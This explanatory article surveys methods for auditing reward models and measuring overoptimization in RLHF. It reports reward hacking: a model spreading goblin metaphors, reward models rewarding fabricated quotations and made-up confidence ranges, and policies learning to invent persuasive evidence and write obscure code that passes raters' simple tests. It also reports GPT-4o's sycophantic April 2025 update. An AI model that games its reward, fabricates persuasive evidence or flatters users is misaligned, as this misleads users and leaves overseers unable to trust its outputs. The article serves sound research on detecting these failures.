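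Ordinary evaluations had missed the model's habit of putting goblins in metaphors. According to OpenAI, a model bug usually shows up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric, which points back to a specific change. But a goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, and a single one can be charming. No evaluation measured how often goblins appeared, and the problem was visible only in counts over many answers.

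The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which partly explains the difference. But the mentions were growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

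To find out, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. It looked at how each reward signal had scored them. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins and high scores occur together only because some tasks tend to produce both. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and this reward was meant to favor playfulness. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it shows how consistent the preference was, not how large.

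OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI thinks reused outputs helped spread the habit further. Some of the rewarded outputs contained it, developers put model outputs into the examples that later models learn to imitate, and those models then produced it more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

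OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the Codex prompt.

The audit tested a word that a researcher had already noticed. A tester with no particular word in mind can run the same comparison for every word and phrase, using a set of prompts with several scored outputs each. For each word, the tester subtracts the average score of the outputs without it from the average score of the outputs with it, prompt by prompt, then ranks the words by that gap. Many of them will be false positives that merely accompany something the reward should favor. In a coding task, for example,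 "assert" might score well because better programs come with tests.

### Splitting a text into features

Counting words works less well for a property like flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and these do capture such properties, but a single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the list into features a person can name. If x is the list, the network computes

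z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The first step measures how strongly each feature is present and sets all but the strongest few to zero. The second step uses those few to build an approximation x̂ of the original list x. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Since the network can use only a few features for any one text, each feature tends to represent a single recognizable property, such as the use of emojis.

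Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply this to preference data. Their input is a set of preference pairs, and their output is a list of described features with an effect on the choice for each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The researchers use 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair.
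2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the two answers.
3. Have another model apply that description to 300 new pairs, and drop the feature if the results don't match its measured strength.
4. Use a regression to estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

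The table gives some of the results from five datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

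Movva and colleagues found that an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, helped an answer on Arena but was the feature that hurt it most in PRISM. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that chosen answers were slightly less human-like in tone in both datasets. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues' score tends to be lower for long, analytical answers, while Movva and colleagues hold length constant and leave out questions with objectively correct answers. Still, a reward model trained on a mix of Arena and PRISM data is trained on conflicting preferences about tone.

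The sustainability result is a good example of a false find about people. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. The raters, 75% of whom described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, were rejecting a digression rather than showing that they didn't care about the environment. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic itself, even when a user asks about it.

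Three outside researchers rated 41 of the 47 significant features helpful, and the features matched many of the reasons raters gave for their choices. The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they miss much of what a reward model can learn. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) had earlier used language models to compress preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as that method did, including one the earlier method had missed, the Arena users' dislike of refusals.

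The method has two limits that matter to anyone worried about wrong answers that read well. It can't learn anything about a feature that never differs within a pair, and neither can a reward model. The researchers also doubt that these lists of numbers encode correctness, so the method is unlikely to pick it up. That doubt is partly why they left out math and coding questions. As published, the method explains people's choices rather than a reward model's scores, but a tester could replace the human labels with the reward model's preferences and run the same steps.

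A more direct approach is to put the autoencoder inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train one on the internal activity of a Llama 3 model, then build a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the features:

r(x, y) = Σ z_i · w_i.

Here z_i is the strength of feature i in the answer and w_i is the weight the reward model has learned for it. At most 0.3% of the features are active for any one answer, so a tester can list every feature that contributed to its score.

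The weak point is the feature names, which GPT-4o writes after reading the passages that activate each feature. A name can fit those passages without describing what the feature responds to. For example, one feature with a positive weight is named "Calculations and programming", and its passages include the last lines of worked solutions, with the answer in a box. You can't tell from the name whether the feature rewards correct calculation or anything laid out like a calculation.

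The LessWrong post *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* describes an earlier attempt to find features inside a preference model. After trying the method, the author doubted that it would find spurious features in a large dataset unaided, and wasn't sure that it worked better than reading the answers the model scores highly. Reading those answers takes little effort, so a tester should probably try that first.

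### Patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids vague names by requiring every candidate pattern to be a line of code. A language model reads a sample of texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as an expression that returns true or false, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. A program runs every expression on every text. The researchers keep a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

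They applied this search to RewardBench 2, where each pattern either favors or disfavors the answer that the benchmark counts as good.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Good answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Bad answers | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Good answers | 25.5 |
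| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Good answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Good answers | 3.6 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. Of the answers that contain the math opener, 86% are good, and the odds ratio implies that only about 21% of the other answers are good.

Ravuru and Srivastava's Math results show that a reward model could gain credit on these questions by favoring a friendly, patient, teaching-style opener, without checking the math. The size of this advantage is unclear, because the search accepts patterns that occur in as few as five examples. They also conclude that the Math part rewards the opener over correctness, which goes further than the labels show. The answers labeled good are the correct ones, and the opener may just be a habit of a model that wrote many of them. This part of the study didn't test any reward models. To find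 out whether a reward model prefers the opener or correctness, a tester would need wrong answers with the opener and right answers without it.

Some of the other patterns are false positives. The Harry Potter houses presumably appear because they are correct answers to one or two questions, and the researchers dismiss the pattern as noise from a particular topic. Apologies are common in good safety answers because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. None of 95 candidate patterns passed in the part of the benchmark that tests precise instructions. The labels there may not depend on surface features, or they may depend on something like tone, which is hard to express in a line of code.

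Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiments, on models that classify texts, show that a model may not rely on an association found in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other had an odds ratio of 10 for the label "contradiction". Editing the combination out didn't significantly change the predictions of either model they tested. That test used only 27 pairs, but the result was similar for movie reviews, where none of the 13 sentiment words and phrases they could test had a significant effect on the model.

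### Proposing explanations and testing them by rewriting

The remaining gap is between a pattern in the data and what the reward model actually rewards, and two recent methods close it by building controlled pairs for every candidate. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for features that a reward model likes and a capable judge dislikes. They start from prompts on one topic, and their output is a short list of such features:

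1. Sample answers from several language models, score them, and ask another model what the high-scoring ones have in common. The request doesn't mention bias, so that the model won't just list well-known ones.
2. Rewrite answers to add or remove each proposed feature, and measure the average change in score.
3. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the same rewrites, as a stand-in for people.
4. Keep the features with the largest disagreement, ask a model for variations on them, and repeat.

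The researchers ran this search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores very well on RM-Bench. On prompts asking for the assistant's political opinions, the search found something no checklist would have included. The discovery began with a chance typo in one of the sampled answers and proceeded as follows.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
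| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spacing on most conversational topics. A search that dropped every failed idea after the first round would have stopped at the spelling errors.

On questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model also favored answers that included a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested a feature of their own, invented details that are subtly false. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered version only 15.6% of the time. On a broad mix of prompts, the same reward model gave lower scores for emojis, exclamations and affirmative phrases. A test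 for chatty style would therefore have found no problem, even though the model rewards made-up quotations that make false answers sound well informed.

The final list had 17 features, from 7 of the 20 topics tried. On a new set of prompts, 10 of the features passed a strict test for both the reward model and the judge. Not all 10 are clearly faults. One is suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, which some designers would want. Wang and colleagues relied on their own reading to remove candidates that didn't seem undesirable to people, and nobody measured people's choices on the rewritten pairs.

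He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from pairs of answers that a reward model has already scored. A language model proposes behaviors that might explain why one answer scored higher. Each proposal must then meet two conditions:

- Adding the behavior to the low-scoring answer raises its score.
- Removing the behavior from the high-scoring answer lowers its score.

Requiring all the conditions guards against some side effects of rewriting. If the rewriting model polishes every answer it rewrites, and polish raises the score, a false proposal will meet the first condition but tend to fail the second. Length is harder to rule out, because adding a behavior usually lengthens an answer and removing it shortens the answer.

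The researchers train the explaining model on both passing and failing proposals. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals met both conditions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Passing once proves little, because a quarter of proposals would pass even if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random. A tester should therefore repeat the test for the same behavior on many pairs.

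He et al. used 50 scored pairs to identify six suspicious behaviors in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details back, mentioning related matters nobody asked about, sounding decisive, and giving precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last behavior adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction that a model's accuracy will be around 70%, though nothing in the prompt supports that range. Fein et al. found that reward models penalize a plain hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". A made-up confidence range seems to raise the score instead, at least with RM-Mistral-7B, so a penalty for one form of hedging doesn't predict how a reward model will score another.

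### Ranking every one-word answer

All of these searches depend on which answers somebody sampled or which ideas a language model generated. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence by testing every possible one-token answer. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model. This produced a complete ranking for each model, and one small model's ranking begins with variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope".

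The rankings differed greatly between reward models, even between some from the same developer. The models also overvalued common tokens. This resembles a preference for typical text, but a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to how predictable it is in a particular answer. The models gave low scores to the names of some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful text taught the models to penalize the words themselves. The scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones when the question asked for something good, and did the reverse when it asked for something bad.

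*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a later study by much of the same team, traces some of the differences in values between reward models to the language models they were built from. An audit of preference labels would not find these inherited biases.

The method's typical false positive is a score that is meaningful only for one-word replies. Users rarely ask what the greatest thing ever is, and Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how the results extend to realistic prompts. The method is best used to suggest possible biases, such as a penalty for naming a group, that a tester can then check in full answers.

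### How to confirm a find

A search that tries enough features will always turn something up. If a tester checks 1,000 features that have no effect and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. There are two common corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of features, so each one needs a p-value below 0.00005. This makes even one false find unlikely but can miss weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

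p_k ≤ 0.05 · k / m,

where m is the number of features and k is the position in the list. It accepts that feature and all those before it. With 1,000 features, the tenth smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false finds among the accepted features to 5%, which suits a first pass if a stricter test follows. The count should include every variation that the search tried and dropped, not just the finalists.

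The stricter test needs a fresh sample, which should contain new prompts as well as new answers. If a tester splits a set of answers at random, answers to the same question can end up in both halves, which may be how the Harry Potter houses passed a check on held-out data. A fresh sample also makes the correction less severe, because it only has to cover the finalists. With 17 finalists, for example, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.003.

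Next, a tester can rewrite outputs to change only the suspected feature and see whether the score changes. In the goblin case, the tester could replace "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and leave the rest alone. If the score didn't change, the reward was probably responding to playfulness in general, and filtering out creature words wouldn't remove the cause. Using several rewriting models, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it less likely that one model's editing habits explain the result.

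Finally, human raters should compare the same rewritten pairs. Users who picked the Nerdy personality may well have enjoyed an occasional mention of goblins. If so, the reward was correct for a single answer, and the problem was repetition. Raters who see one pair at a time can't detect this repetition, so some of them should read twenty or thirty answers in a row from the same model before they choose.

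## Measuring what happens when a policy is trained against the reward

A reward model can pass every test described so far and still reinforce bad behavior in a policy. Those tests use a fixed set of answers, so an answer that the reward model badly overrates counts as only one mistake. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, including overrated ones, even if they were rare at first.

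The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, where a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores without any training.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a policy's answers to a set of factual questions fall into three groups.

| Kind of answer | Share of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 1.0 |
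| Wrong and plain | 35% | 0 |
| Wrong and very natural | 5% | 1.2 |

This reward model ranks right above wrong in 87.5% of pairs, because 35 of every 40 wrong answers are plain. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the sample contains at least one right answer and no natural wrong one. The chance of drawing no natural wrong answers is 0.95^N. Subtracting the chance that all N answers are wrong and plain gives

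accuracy = 0.95^N − 0.35^N.

| N | Right answers | Natural wrong answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 1.02 |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | 1.11 |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 1.19 |

Accuracy peaks at 81% when N is 3, then falls sharply. The average score keeps rising with N, so a developer who watched only the score would choose the largest N and get answers that sound natural but are almost all wrong. This is called overoptimization, which means pushing a reward so far that the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

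Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Under the formula for the optimal policy, lowering the penalty β from 0.5 to 0.05 would reduce the share of correct answers from 83% to 18%. The other 82% would be wrong but natural-sounding.

A second reward model could have the same pairwise accuracy and cause no trouble. Suppose it scores every wrong answer 0, seven in eight right answers 1.0, and the remaining right answers −0.1. It also ranks right above wrong in 87.5% of pairs, but best-of-4 is right 95% of the time and best-of-16 almost always. The underrated right answers are just not selected. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish underrating some right answers from overrating a few wrong ones, which is far more dangerous.

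*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that the damage depends on how a reward's errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors. It cites an analysis in which true quality under a flawed reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore has to measure how true quality changes during optimization for each combination of policy and reward model.

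### Running the test

1. Choose prompts with an independent check of correctness, like the one used to audit the labels.
2. Sample a large pool of answers to each prompt from the policy. Record each answer's score, whether it is correct, and its surface features, such as length, tone, hedges and lists.
3. For N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, calculate the average score, accuracy and level of each feature among the answers that best-of-N would keep.
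4. Plot all of these against N, and find the point where accuracy stops rising and the score does not.
5. Repeat the measurements on saved checkpoints from a real training run, with training steps in place of N, and stop training where the two curves part.

One pool is enough for every N up to its size. If a pool has S answers, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the answer in position k is the best of a random N with probability

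C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's correctness by this probability gives the expected accuracy, with less noise than drawing random samples again and again.

Best-of-N is a useful first test because it takes little compute, but it only finds answers that the policy already writes occasionally. Sixty-four samples will rarely include an answer that occurs once in 10,000. Reinforcement learning updates the policy repeatedly and can eventually make such an answer common, so step 5 is still needed even if the best-of-N curve shows no problem.

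*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of these curves from training a legal-reasoning model. The last column is a score for how lawyerly the answers look.

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy | Lawyerly style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.937 |

These accuracies come from 84 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points. The drop in accuracy is clear in the full run of 476 steps, though. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong during training and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legalese. The paper describes the exploit as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that avoid a verdict rather than from false ones.

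Plotting length alone would miss some exploits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy to write explanations against deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored every output. Under one weakened checker, the training score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Citation counts diverged from those in the other runs within the first third of training, but word counts looked normal. Typicality is also worth plotting, since even a small bonus for it makes the policy favor its most probable answers more strongly.

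Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a feature that accompanies quality in the policy's answers can become more common even if the reward model has no bias toward it. An increase in a feature therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is biased toward it, but controlled pairs can show whether it is.

### The overoptimization curves

The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

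The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described its path in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats at N = 16. The two curves are

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it stops rising. This β is unrelated to the penalty of the same name. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the maximum gain and the distance the policy can move before the gold reward starts to fall. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

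Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize any sooner. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

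This design can miss natural-sounding errors because its gold reward comes from a model trained on people's choices. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate such errors, both scores will rise together and the curve will show no problem.

Later studies found similar curves with other kinds of reward:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.
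- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on rubric scores. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.
- *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found a milder pattern in open models. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing.

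Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can optimize with a given number of labels. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original policy.

The formula assumes that the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is then about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't be used to identify an answer much better than the best of 2M draws. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further can't be expected to help and may do harm.

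To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, trained much smaller proxies, and raised N as high as 8,192. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm of M fit almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. More labels do let a developer optimize further, but the labels here came from the gold model, so the experiment doesn't show whether more labels would fix errors that raters make.

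### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange, and chat replies with synthetic labels (RLCD).

They grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Answers in a group have nearly the same length, so any gain within it must come from something other than length. The last column gives the share of the total gain that remained after this adjustment.

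| Data | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is less precise than it looks, because few answers from the trained policy were short enough to fall in the same length group as the originals. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more.

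Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest at a target length L. Language models standing in for human raters compared the results with the original model's answers. The length-trained policy won 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

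Another comparison suggests that the judges didn't simply like long answers. Taking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model produced longer text than the length-trained policy, yet won only 48% of the time. Training on length must therefore have changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy had to add description instead. Their results show that a rise in reward can be almost entirely a rise in length, but nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate.

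### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but the most accurate model does not always produce the best policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used reward models of varying accuracy to train policies to give relevant, factual and complete answers. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. Separate high-accuracy models graded the policies, so the result depends on their judgments.

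*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why an accurate reward model can still be ineffective for training. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose two reward models both rank every right answer above every wrong one. The first gives right answers 1.0 and wrong answers 0. Among the answers the policy usually writes, the second gives right ones 0.51 and wrong ones 0.50, and its scores differ widely only for answers the policy almost never writes. The second reward model is just as accurate but gives the policy very little to learn from.

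Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt and their mean score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with scores from a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The table shows how well each property of a reward model predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

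| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of answer | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the experiment compared only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to be perfectly accurate with very low variance. The correlations also come from early in training. With longer training, policies trained on a proxy stopped improving on the true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes got worse.

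High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, because a model that gives much higher scores to friendly or elaborate prose also has high variance. One public reward model in the study had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest gains in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies. In best-of-N sampling, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

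Other studies have looked for benchmarks that predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark, which matched the task, explained more than 60%.

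*R-Align* (2026) reports that, for judges that write out their reasons, the correctness of the verdicts only weakly predicted training results. A score that also counted the soundness of the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes judges that did better on validation tests when they reasoned first, but lost some of that advantage, and often did worse, when a policy was trained against them.

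Even RewardBench 2, whose scores generally track performance in use, is a poor guide for choosing among strong reward models. Malik and colleagues list eight strong reward models that they class as "on-policy". Their benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Once a benchmark has ruled out the weak reward models, trying the rest with the actual policy is a better way to choose among them.

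### When training makes errors harder for people to see

If training makes wrong answers read better, human raters may also become worse at catching them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five raters could consult the story and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

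The researchers trained the reading policy once with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. A false positive in the table is a wrong answer that a rater accepted as correct, counted on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

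| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

False positives rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task, while the policies' actual performance barely changed. The raters put in at least as much effort when judging the trained policies. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

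The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers than the original policy, which sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. The trained programming policy wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the raters' simple tests. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

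As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did little better than chance on the misleading programs, although it works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Three researchers who had planned to build on the study later inspected its code and found serious problems with the reading task. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy, so in most cases the policy lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward models received no story text during training, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained policy answered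 with the same letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could read long texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the judge, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. The reward also rose, so there was no sign of overoptimization.

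They also cut the stories again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the older model or its prompts may have contributed.

The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment. They did find that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, which may have caused some of the wrong programs.

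The original team stood by its claim that the deception was unintended. It replied that many developers with less computing power than the largest labs also truncate texts. It also said it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source. The critics objected that the paper doesn't mention this choice. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the main text presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't discuss the omission.

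Raters who had the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained, and nobody has shown those counts to be mistaken. But the critique makes the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect much weaker than it first appeared, and the size of the effect on the reading task probably reflects the missing text. The study is still good evidence of a narrower danger. If the judge can't check the facts and the policy can't find them, the policy has almost no way to increase its reward except by writing more persuasively. Developers can check for this before training by confirming that both the judge and the policy receive the whole source.

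### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users encountered a similar failure when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to the use of memory, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early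 assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

The update went through three kinds of check that could have caught the problem:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
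| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in tone and style |

OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so the trial was not much of an independent check on it. Users may well approve of flattering advice before finding out whether it was any good.

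OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It planned to let users opt in to early testing and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback used for training.

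## Correcting the reward and checking the correction

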